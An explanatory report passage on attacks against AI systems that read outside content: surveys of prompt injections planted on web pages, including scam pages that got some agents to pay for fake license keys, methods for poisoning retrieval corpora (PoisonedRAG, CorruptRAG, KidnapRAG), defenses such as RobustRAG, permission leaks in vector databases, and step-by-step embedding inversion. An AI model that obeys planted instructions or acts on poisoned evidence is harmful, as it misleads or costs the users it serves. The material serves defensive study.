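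| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots, searched for known phrases, then sorted by Google's Gemini model and checked by people | Pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of businesses, keeping AI away; a few attempts at theft or destruction | Not tested |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus results from two other search services; 3,963 known phrases, then review of the matches | 15,387 injections: 8,894 to disrupt AI systems, 4,093 to protect content, 13 to steal data; some had several aims | Models obeyed in up to 8% of laboratory runs, depending on model size and page format |
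| Zscaler | Two campaigns using fraudulent websites | Payment for a fake software license; promotion of a fake cryptocurrency site | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |

Much of this planted text comes from website owners who object to automated scraping of their pages. In the Common Crawl data, Khodayari and colleagues traced 80.6% of injections to the site's operator. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are instructions not to reuse personal details, or to include a certain word when filling in a form so that the site can detect AI systems. All are meant to change what a model does, but few would harm its user.

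Planted instructions are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 of 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about 8 in every million. Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine targeted system prompts and four targeted secrets.

These counts probably miss the more skillful attacks. A search for known phrases misses injections that avoid them, as the EchoLeak email deliberately did. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a site could show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. Google's finding that the attacks were unsophisticated may therefore partly reflect the search method.

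Security companies' descriptions can make crude attempts sound more dangerous than they are. Unit 42 rates severity by what the author wanted, even if the text could not work, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical. One page that Sewani presents as an attempt to steal an API key (a credential for a software service) may be part of a hacking game, because its text also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Two of Sewani's other examples are instructions to write a poem about corn and to use the word "cows" repeatedly.

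### Signs of organized crime

Some of the planted text is clearly meant for fraud. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden injections on one page, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. The page's author had labeled the hiding methods in the code, as if testing which would get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad reviewer. Unit 42 and Sewani both list another injection meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal.

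Sewani takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all injections. But anyone can copy a well-known phrase, so repetition alone is weak evidence of organization. Google found a more elaborate injection that seemed to come from an automated search engine optimization suite, which suggests that commercial tools have begun to include the technique.

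Zscaler has better evidence of an organized operation. The first campaign it describes used a website posing as documentation for a Python library. Hidden text told coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 license key, and the site also tried to sell the key to human developers. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, which linked to similar sites. One of those sites was a running-shoe page that Unit 42 had listed in March as a separate case.

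To test whether the campaign could work, Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model accepted the fake site when it also had the real one for comparison. Without the real one, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

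No real money was at risk, although Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site asked for. Zscaler suggests that its owner may have used it in earlier attacks, so the payments do not show that this campaign tricked any agent.

Khodayari and colleagues tested ordinary web injections on a simpler task. They chose 100 at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. Across all models, plain text was the riskiest format. Models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of plain-text runs, compared with 1.1% of runs using the page's HTML. The HTML shows that the page's author hid the text, and that clue is lost when software extracts only the words. Small models followed the instructions in 8% of plain-text runs,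 while closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, did so in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. None of the models had tools, so the tests do not show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

### Whether attacks are increasing

Google repeated its search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, but it found few serious attacks overall, so the increase may be small in absolute terms.

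Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports a steeper rise. Check Point, a security company that inspects prompts for its customers, detected about five times as many long malicious prompts in May 2026 as in March. In May, they made up nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. Long injections are more typical of documents and web pages than of text typed by users, so Check Point considers the increase consistent with indirect injection becoming a routine attack path.

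A higher detection rate may reflect new activity by attackers, but it also depends on who the customers are and what the detector flags. A new customer whose agents read many web pages or an update to the detector could raise the rate even if attackers did nothing new. A flagged prompt might also come from a company testing its own defenses. *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026*, Rojas-Carulla's earlier analysis of attacks from late 2025, drew partly on Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which players try to hack AI agents. A detection also records only an attempt, which the product may have blocked.

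### The missing victims

None of the five web studies identifies a person or company that lost data or money to prompt injection. Google's explanation is that attackers didn't find injection worth the effort, because it seemed exotic and difficult and AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions even when compromised. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and criminals automate their work. The low success rates that Khodayari and colleagues measured fit Google's explanation, at least for crude injections.

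Some victims may also not know they were attacked. Attacks like EchoLeak and Shadowleak leave little for the user to notice, and they arrive by email, which studies of public web pages do not cover. Those studies are therefore better evidence that crude injections on public pages have done little harm than that targeted attacks on company assistants are rare.

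## Poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation

Most of the planted text in the web studies gives AI systems instructions, but false statements alone can also mislead them. In March 2026, a televised consumer-protection investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it across the web. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices.

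The chatbots searched for products and reported what they found, as their users had asked. A model that ignored every command in retrieved text would still be vulnerable to this kind of poisoning, because RAG depends on the model treating retrieved text as information. False facts can also be harder to detect than commands. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) caught every injected instruction in its tests, but had more difficulty with facts changed inside existing documents.

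### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

The standard account of the attack comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker picks a target question *Q* and a false target answer *R*, then adds a passage *P* to the corpus. Two things must happen for the attack to work:

retrieval condition: P is among the k passages that the search returns for Q

generation condition: the model answers R when it reads P alone

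The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high but contains no answer, while a well-written false paragraph may rank too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, *P = S ⊕ I*, where *S* gets the passage retrieved and *I* supplies the false answer. In the simplest version, *S* is a copy of the question and *I* is a short paragraph written by another language model. On one set of questions, the attack succeeded 3% of the time with *S* alone, 69% with *I* alone and 97% with both.

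Suppose a seller of cheap pump seals wants an order from Maya's company. The target question is "Which seal fits the Harlow pump?" The right answer is the HS-20, but the seller wants the assistant to answer "the KX-9". The software retrieves five passages, which before the attack are the pump manual (similarity score 0.86), a parts list (0.83), a service report (0.79), a purchase order (0.74) and a storage guide (0.70). The first four mention the HS-20, and the storage guide mentions no seal. The seller's passages open with the question itself, so they score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91.

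We assume for now that the model gives whichever answer appears in the most passages. The last column shows how often Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded in practice when that many of the five retrieved passages were planted.

| Planted | The five passages retrieved | HS-20 vs. KX-9 | Majority answer | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual, parts list, service report, purchase order, storage guide | 4 to 0 | HS-20 | Not applicable |
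| 1 | Planted (0.95), manual, parts list, service report, purchase order | 4 to 1 | HS-20 | 48% |
| 2 | Planted (0.95, 0.93), manual, parts list, service report | 3 to 2 | HS-20 | 76% |
| 3 | Planted (0.95, 0.93, 0.91), manual, parts list | 2 to 3 | KX-9 | 84% |

The first planted passage displaces only the storage guide, but the second and third each displace a passage that contains the right answer. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this displacement and points out that it happens before the model has acted on anything.

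Measured attack success rates are much higher than they would be if models simply followed the majority of retrieved passages. A single planted passage among five succeeded about half the time. One likely reason is that a planted passage answers the question directly, whereas genuine passages may mention the answer only in passing or not at all.

### What PoisonedRAG found

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions for each collection and five planted passages per question. Against PaLM 2, a large Google model, the attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. GPT-4 was almost as vulnerable. The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any output that contained the false answer. Some of the planted texts were set in "an alternate universe", and GPT-4 sometimes repeated the false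 answer with that qualification and then gave the correct one. When people checked GPT-4's outputs on the first collection, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

The attacker in these tests could not read the corpus or query the model, but did know the exact wording of the question. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time on the first collection. The planted passages appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers. A company that checks its assistant with a fixed list of test questions would therefore probably miss the attack.

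The tests favored the attacker in one respect. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so nearly everything the model read was false. When the system retrieved 50 passages, success on the second collection fell to 41%, which is still high for an attacker who wrote a tenth of the text. The models tested are now several generations old, so these numbers are best treated as historical results, not as estimates for current models.

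### One document, one word, one relation

Later attacks needed less from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question. One version of its method, CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as its replacement. The genuine passages then look out of date, so the planted text can succeed even when they outnumber it. In the pump example, the seller would claim that the KX-9 had replaced the HS-20.

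*Phantom* (2024) describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to guess the user's question. The planted document takes effect when a chosen word appears in the query, whatever else the query contains. By choosing "Harlow", the seller could influence answers about prices, repairs and deliveries without anticipating the specific questions. The attack can produce biased or harmful output as well as factual errors.

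Some systems search a graph instead of a list of passages. Software builds the graph by extracting entities and their relations from the documents, such as "the Harlow pump uses the HS-20 seal", then retrieves the part relevant to the question. Ordinary poisoned passages work poorly against such systems, according to *KEPo* (2026). The paper's attack plants a dated series of events that ends in the false fact, so the graph records that fact as the latest development.

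*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) shows why using a graph can increase the damage from false content once it has been added. Many questions may depend on one relation, so if an attacker adds a competing relation, with a false explanation of when and why the fact changed, all of those questions may get wrong answers. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, by contrast, need at least one new passage for each question.

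### Rerankers

In PoisonedRAG's main tests, the search results went straight to the model. Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and keeps the best few. Comparing embeddings is faster but less precise, because the software computes the question's embedding and the passage's embedding separately.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reranker trained only on harmless documents. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of one version of CorruptRAG from 85.8% to 3.0%. The system added the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, so a planted passage gained nothing by repeating the question.

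Yang and colleagues then wrote passages that the reranker would favor. These passages state the false answer in the first sentence, stay on topic and read like an encyclopedia. They raised the attack's success rate to 63.0%. An attacker who also had a copy of the reranker could improve the ranking further by changing about 1% of the characters, which raised the rate to 72.2%. With one planted document instead of five, the rate was 58.6% on the same collection and 31.6% on another.

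These figures come from small open models in a weak system. With no attack, it answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct answer for the false passages to displace. More generally, a defense can look strong because nobody has yet designed an attack to get around it. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) makes a similar point about splitting documents into passages. Most earlier attacks were tested without realistic splitting, which could separate the copied question from the false paragraph. The paper then builds an attack that accounts for this.

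### Agents that search for themselves

An agent can search again when the first results look doubtful, which seems to help against simple poisoning. When Zou and colleagues tried their attack on an agent, the attack's success rate fell to between 52% and 72%. But repeated searching also lets an attacker influence the agent's later queries. *KidnapRAG* (2026) uses three documents in sequence. The first turns up in the agent's opening search, the second leads the agent to reword its next query, and the third supplies false evidence for that query. *FORGE* (2026) describes the same weakness in research agents, which plan later searches around what they find early.

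In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four miniature internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that no model could answer from memory. Six OpenAI models then answered 587 questions with a search tool. In half of the runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search's results. With that article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

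The agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, and several genuine articles contradicted the false one, yet they rarely searched further and stayed confident in their wrong answers. The test favored the attacker because the software forced the false article into first place, which would take some work to achieve on the real web. Newer models have since surpassed all six that were tested, so current agents may not show a drop of the same size.

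Bi and colleagues tested ten newer agents on shopping questions, using a corpus of 72,039 real web pages and 770 poisoned ones. The poisoned pages promoted made-up brands but contained no commands. The team presented each false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, as part of a natural-looking guide or ranking, and with apparent support from ratings, certificates and reports. The agents got worse at recognizing the false evidence as it seemed better supported.

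Agents that ran their own searches endorsed fewer fake brands than models that received all the pages at once, but they were not consistently better at recognizing fake evidence. An agent can apparently leave out a fake product without detecting anything wrong with it. A prompt urging caution made the agents check more often, but once an agent had treated a fake brand as credible, checking rarely led it to drop the brand.

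### Who can add a document

All of these attacks require the attacker to get text into the corpus. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes this as realistic for open or weakly governed sources that accept documents from outsiders. What else the attacker can do depends on the source.

Anyone can edit a public wiki, and an attacker can also read the competing pages, which PoisonedRAG (Zou et al.) does not assume. The paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Other editors may soon reverse a false edit, but if a company copied the page before then, its assistant will keep using the false version until the company updates its copy.

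A company's shared drive is harder for an attacker to reach. Zou and colleagues suggest that an insider could plant the document, but an attacker could also use a stolen account or a supplier's brochure that an employee saves to the wrong folder. An insider can test a planted passage by asking the assistant about it, so assuming the attacker cannot query the system is too optimistic here. However, a permission check limits the damage to people who can open the file, and the drive's records usually show who added it.

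A support-ticket queue accepts text from outsiders by design. If a company makes its tickets searchable, a customer can submit the same false claim in ten different wordings. If the same store feeds a public chatbot, the customer can also ask the target question and see whether the answer has changed. The attacker probably cannot read other people's tickets, but the PoisonedRAG attack worked without access to the other documents in the store. Indexing only staff-approved resolutions would largely block this route.

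The success of a poisoning attack also depends on how much competing evidence exists. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) uses the term "information monopoly" for topics on which a planted text faces little competition, such as hacking puzzles documented mostly in Korean. Many internal company questions may be similar. If only one old manual names the right seal, one planted passage is enough to match the number of correct sources.

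### Controlling, ranking and filtering sources

Restricting who may add content is the most direct defense, because a passage that never enters the corpus cannot meet the retrieval condition. It works well for a price list that two people maintain but badly for a ticket archive, which is useful because customers write in it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists provenance controls as a further option. If each passage carries a record of its author and origin, the search can exclude some sources for some questions, such as customers' tickets when someone asks which parts to buy.

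The software can also rank trusted sources higher. This would have helped in the pump example, where the manual should outrank a note from an unknown seller. But the ranking must be based on something the attacker cannot fake. Expert reviews, a site's reputation and a document's date are not reliable enough, since Apollo-9 had expert reviews, strangers can edit Wikipedia, and dates are easy to invent.

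Filters look for signs of poisoning in the text itself. One sign is high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts the text poorly, as it does with garbled text. The evidence on perplexity filters is mixed. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity could not separate their poisoned passages from clean ones, but according to *SilentRetrieval* (2026), text like theirs is highly vulnerable to detection by such a filter. Zou and colleagues' result is hard to interpret because the tool they name for calculating perplexity is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign the probabilities that the calculation requires.

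Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 for the same purpose. Their planted passages had an average perplexity of 55, against 32 for clean ones, but the two ranges overlapped substantially. A threshold low enough to catch most of the planted passages would also remove many genuine documents. The filter probably works better against passages that an attacker has optimized into strings of unrelated words than against fluent ones.

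Removing duplicates had no effect on the attack in Zou and colleagues' tests. Their filter deleted only exact copies, and a language model can easily word the same false claim in five different ways.

### Answering from each passage separately

The majority rule in the pump example was a simplification, but a system can be built to follow one. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in RobustRAG, an "isolate-then-aggregate" defense. The model reads each passage separately and either answers the question or replies that it doesn't know. Ordinary software then combines the answers. A planted passage can fully control the answer the model draws from it, but it cannot change how the model reads the manual.

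For multiple-choice questions, combining the answers is a simple vote, and it comes with a guarantee. Suppose the system retrieves *k* passages and the attacker can plant at most *k′* of them. The planted passages push out at most *k′* clean ones, so the top *k − k′* clean passages still vote. If the leading answer among them has *v₁* votes and the runner-up has *v₂*, the leader is certain to win when

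v₁ − v₂ > k′

because the attacker can add no more than *k′* votes to the runner-up. With two planted passages in the pump example, the manual, parts list and service report still give the HS-20 three votes, and no other seal has any. Since 3 − 0 > 2, the HS-20 wins whatever the planted passages contain. With three planted passages, only two clean votes remain, and 2 − 0 is less than 3. The guarantee is gone, and the KX-9 wins.

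Free-text answers are harder to count, since "HS-20" and "you need the HS-20 seal" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer again using only the rest. To certify a result, a tester works out every set of keywords that could remain after an attack, runs the model on each set, and checks the worst outcome. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works.

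Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news, with a small model, ten retrieved passages and one planted. It answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, about the same as an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that no single planted passage would produce a wrong answer. That figure is a minimum, and some of the other questions also withstood actual attacks. Under a PoisonedRAG attack, RobustRAG still answered 72% correctly and gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary system.

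The guarantee depends on the limit *k′*. When half of the ten passages were planted, the certified share fell to zero. Yang and colleagues later reported that their attack succeeded 69.2% of the time against RobustRAG, only slightly less than the 72.2% without it. But they planted five passages for a system that read five, and on average about four of the five it read were false. No vote could have recovered the correct answer under those conditions, so their result falls outside the guarantee and does not contradict it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a customer who can submit ten tickets. Counting one vote per author might help, if accounts are hard to create.

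Questions that need several passages at once are another problem. If one document gives the pump's model number and another lists seals by model number, neither is enough on its own to answer Maya's question. Putting passages into small groups helps, but a single planted passage can then spoil more text.

The certificate also applies to a test set, not to an answer in daily use. Calculating it requires clean passages and the correct answer, and Maya's assistant can't verify either. Responses are also slower. Xiang and colleagues found that they took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, and in Yang and colleagues' setup the time for 100 questions rose from about 3 minutes to 25.

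### Tracing a bad answer and cleaning the corpus

None of these defenses is complete, so a company also needs a way to recover from an attack. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button for reporting wrong answers. When a user reports one, the system passes the question and answer to a tracing tool, which looks for the passages responsible. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) addresses the same task.

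If the system has logged which passages the model read, an investigator may have only five to check. Giving the model each passage alone tests the generation condition directly, by showing which passages lead to the false answer. This is more reliable than removing passages one at a time, which can fail when several planted passages agree, because the remaining ones still produce the false answer. Neither test can distinguish a planted passage from an honest mistake, so someone still has to find out which seal is correct and who wrote the passage. Wrong answers also have causes other than poisoning, and Zou and colleagues consider such manual checks too slow to be a practical defense.

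Tracing is harder when the source is a web page. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that when readers cannot open a citation in a report, they cannot tell whether the agent made it up, the owner deleted the page, or the site showed the agent something different. Saving a copy of each page as the agent received it would settle this.

Once the company finds a planted passage, it can quarantine the source document by blocking it from search while keeping it as evidence. Removing one passage may not be enough. In the pump example, if the seller had planted six passages, the sixth would move into the top five as soon as one of the others disappeared. It therefore makes sense to quarantine everything from the same account until someone has reviewed it, and to search for other documents that make the same claim.

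Deleting the original file may leave its passages and embeddings in the vector database, because they are stored separately. The company has to delete them too, or rebuild the index from documents it trusts. In a graph-based system, it also has to remove the relations the software extracted from the document. An agent may have saved the false claim in its memory, and rebuilding the index will not remove it from there. After the rebuild, staff can ask the reported question again in several wordings, then use the logs to find other people whose answers drew on the same document.

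## Vector databases: who can search them and what embeddings reveal

An attacker needs a way to write to a document store to poison it. Reading from it is easier, because everyone who uses a company's assistant searches the store behind it. What leaks depends partly on whether the search applies the original documents' permissions, and partly on what someone who obtained the database could learn from its embeddings.

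### How an index loses permissions

The software that builds the index for Maya's assistant has to open every document, so it runs under an account that can read nearly everything, including personnel files and the legal department's drafts. Each source system keeps its own list of who may open which file. If the software copies the text and embeddings into the vector database without those lists, every search covers the whole collection, regardless of who is asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that vector databases arrived without the access controls that older databases developed over forty years. Early releases of several had no authentication, so they did not check who was connecting.

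Telling the model to keep salaries secret is a weak substitute for a permission check, because the salaries are already in the context window. According to the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, an operator cannot control which users get which facts out of a language model's weights, but can set access rights for the documents and for areas of the vector database.

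A vector database that copies file permissions exactly can still expose sensitive documents if the original permissions were too broad. Suppose someone in human resources saved a plan for job cuts in a folder open to all staff. Nobody in purchasing knew about the folder, and a keyword search for "layoffs" would have missed the plan because it says "headcount adjustment". An embedding search matches by meaning, so when a purchasing employee asks whether her team is safe next year, the assistant may well show her the plan.

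Security teams call this oversharing. Maya always had permission to open the file, but it was protected because she could not have found it. No filter will catch this, because her permission is valid. The company has to correct the permissions, or keep doubtful folders out of the index until someone has reviewed them.

### Separate indexes, early filters and late filters

A software company that serves many customers can give each one a separate index, which is called tenant isolation. This is the simplest design to get right, because a search for one customer never includes another's documents. The DSK recommends checking whether documents can be separated this way while preparing them, since some may need to be split.

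Separate indexes work less well inside one company, where departments share many files. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes that with one index per role, the database must store *m* copies of any vector that *m* roles share. The duplication grows when people hold several roles, because each combination of roles needs its own index. Ten roles allow up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

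The alternative is a shared index with a filter, which can run before or after the search. Suppose Maya asks, "What is planned for the Harlow contract?" and the software wants the four nearest passages. These are the top seven in the whole collection:

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | May Maya read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Board memo on replacing Harlow | 0.93 | No |
| 2 | Draft termination letter | 0.91 | No |
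| 3 | Pump contract | 0.88 | Yes |
| 4 | Budget without Harlow | 0.86 | No |
| 5 | Delivery schedule | 0.82 | Yes |
| 6 | Maya's notes from a meeting with Harlow | 0.79 | Yes |
| 7 | Supplier scorecard | 0.74 | Yes |

A late filter runs after the search has picked the top four passages and removes those Maya may not read, which leaves only the pump contract. An early filter removes every passage she may not read before the search picks its top four, so she gets the contract, the schedule, the notes and the scorecard.

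Filtering after the search also leaks information. A search for the four nearest passages always finds four in a store this large, so if the assistant lists one source, Maya can infer that three restricted passages were close to her question. She could then ask about replacing Harlow with a particular competitor and see whether the list shrinks further. She would learn roughly what the restricted documents are about without reading them. Filtering only after the model has written its answer would be even worse, because the board memo could already have influenced the wording.

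One remedy is to fetch extra candidates. If Maya may read a share *p* of the passages and the software needs *k* that she can read, it should fetch about *k/p*. Here that is 4 ÷ (4/7) = 7, which is just enough. If she could read only 5% of the collection, it would be 80. The formula assumes that readable passages are spread evenly, but questions about confidential matters tend to match restricted passages, so *k/p* may be too few.

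Early filtering avoids both problems but can be slow or inaccurate. A large vector database uses an approximate index to find a promising region quickly, without comparing the query with every embedding, but this misses some good matches. If Maya can read little in that region, the search mostly examines vectors she isn't allowed to see. *Don't Stir the Pot!* reports that recall, the share of the truly nearest passages that the search finds, then drops unless the search examines more candidates. The paper favors partitioning the data by access rights, so that the search needs extra candidates only where a partition mixes permitted and forbidden vectors.

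Graph-based retrieval needs a permission check at every step, because a search can start at a permitted document and follow a relation to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists a system called Retrieval Pivot that performs these checks.

Giving each customer a separate index is usually worth the extra storage. Within a company, filtering early seems the better default because it typically fails by missing a passage rather than disclosing one.

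### When permissions change after indexing

Suppose human resources restricts the folder containing the job-cuts plan on Monday morning. If the vector database uses a copy of the permissions from Sunday night, the assistant will keep showing the plan to people who have lost access until that copy is updated. The software could instead check each candidate result's permissions in the source system during the search. This ensures the permissions are current, but it slows the search and fails when the source system is down.

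A sensible compromise is to filter early with the copied permissions, then check the few remaining passages against the source's current permissions. Maya may still get too few results, but only if a permission has changed since the last update. Newly granted access takes effect late, which is inconvenient but doesn't leak data.

With a separate index for each role, if Maya moves to another department, the software can search a different index for her. But if a document's permissions change, the software has to add or remove its vectors in every affected index. In either design, an answer or memory note that the assistant saved before the change may still contain the restricted text.

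People who are allowed to search a database can also search it for the wrong purpose. The DSK says that staff who use one system for several purposes need a separate role for each purpose, and must have the correct role before they query. For example, someone in human resources who is allowed to read medical notes to arrange sick pay should not be able to retrieve them while planning a training course.

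### Recovering text from an embedding

These filters control what a search returns, but someone who copies the database gets the embeddings directly. Many developers have assumed that this would be harmless because a list of numbers looks nothing like the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes how this assumption leads some organizations to delete the text and keep only the embeddings, believing that they have kept less personal data.

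Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues challenged the assumption in 2023 with a method called vec2text. The attacker needs a stolen embedding and the ability to run the same embedding model, which for a commercial model means paying for an account. The attack, known as embedding inversion, works as follows:

1. The attacker runs millions of public texts through the embedding model, which gives pairs of texts and embeddings.
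2. From these pairs, the attacker trains an "inverter", a model that takes an embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
3. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
4. A second model, the "corrector", receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the similarity stops improving.

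Imagine again that embeddings have only two numbers. The stolen one is (3, 4), and it came from the sentence "Harlow delivers the pumps on June 17." The inverter's first guess is "The pumps arrive in June," whose embedding is (4, 3). The similarity is 0.96 and the difference is (−1, 1). The corrector learned in training which direction different changes in wording move an embedding, so it might add the supplier's name. If the next guess scores 0.99, the attacker can tell it is closer without knowing the original sentence. An embedding model can embed any text, so the attacker can keep comparing new guesses with the stolen vector.

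In the strongest setting that Morris and colleagues reported, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered personal information from embeddings of clinical notes. Those results are for models from several years ago and texts of about two dozen words.

Elaasar and Lopes applied the same method to two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and to an older open model, GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each kind, all in English and 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces.

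| Kind of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased requests | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are well below 92%. They do not show that embeddings have become safer, because the two studies used different texts and settings, and a longer search might have recovered more. In this study, both commercial models leaked more than the old one for every kind of text. When the attack failed on ordinary prose, its guesses were usually still close to the original in meaning.

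The health figure comes from requests of the sort people type into a chatbot, not patient records. Many may follow common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which are easier to guess. The study also didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which often matter most for privacy. A reconstruction could convey the general sense of a medical note but name the wrong patient. Longer passages are probably harder to recover word for word, since an embedding has the same length however much text it represents.

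Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker would only need to train them once to use them on any stolen database with the same embedding model. Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A general language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker uses the victim's embedding model to find which ones have embeddings closest to the stolen one. Every reconstruction attack compared in the paper needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs.

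### Translating embeddings from an unknown model

An attacker who doesn't know which model produced the embeddings cannot check guesses in this way, because embeddings from different models are not directly comparable, even when they come from the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which addresses this by translating embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker can run. It doesn't need examples of the same text embedded by both models.

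The idea resembles lining up two unlabeled maps of one city, drawn at different angles. The street pattern is enough to match them. Embedding models likewise tend to arrange texts in similar patterns, with invoices near other invoices and recipes near other recipes. For an embedding *u* from the unknown model, the translation is

translation of u = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

where *A₁* converts *u* into a shared format, *T* processes it there, and *B₂* converts the result into the known model's format. All three are neural networks, and they learn under three main pressures. A separate network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible. Translating an embedding there and back should return the original. And texts that were close together before translation should remain so afterward. When Jha and colleagues dropped the last requirement for one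 pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero.

The researchers trained each translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, with each model embedding different texts. Then they translated new embeddings and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates belonged to the same text. It did 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, which differed greatly from the training texts, the range was 1% to 100%, and the best results came from models built on the same underlying network.

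After translating the embeddings, the attacker still has to invert them. Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 company emails. For the best pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed some information about 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. This could be a name or that the email was about an expense report. Such details are much less than the full text, and a vague but lucky guess could also count.

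The attack's success also depends on how many embeddings the attacker has stolen. With 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model, one translator still matched 81% correctly, but with 10,000 it matched only 1%. A small database therefore has some protection if the attacker doesn't know which model produced its embeddings. This protection is unreliable, since an attacker who has broken into the database may well find the model's name in its settings.

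Inversion matters most when embeddings are copied without their text, for example to an outside hosting company, a cache or a backup. In many databases an attacker doesn't need it, because the passages are stored in plain text next to the embeddings.

### Finding out whether a document is in the store

Membership inference is a more limited attack than inversion, which tries to recover unknown text from a stolen embedding. In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or a good idea of what it says, and wants to know whether the store contains it. *DCMI* (2025) defines the attack as a function that takes the document, the store and whatever else the attacker knows, and outputs 1 if the document is present and 0 if not. The attack can work through an ordinary chat window, without a stolen embedding.

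Learning that someone's data is in a dataset can reveal sensitive information about them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of a rowing club in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Working out that Alex's data was in the club's dataset reveals that Alex is a member. The same inference from a clinic's store of addiction cases would be far more harmful.

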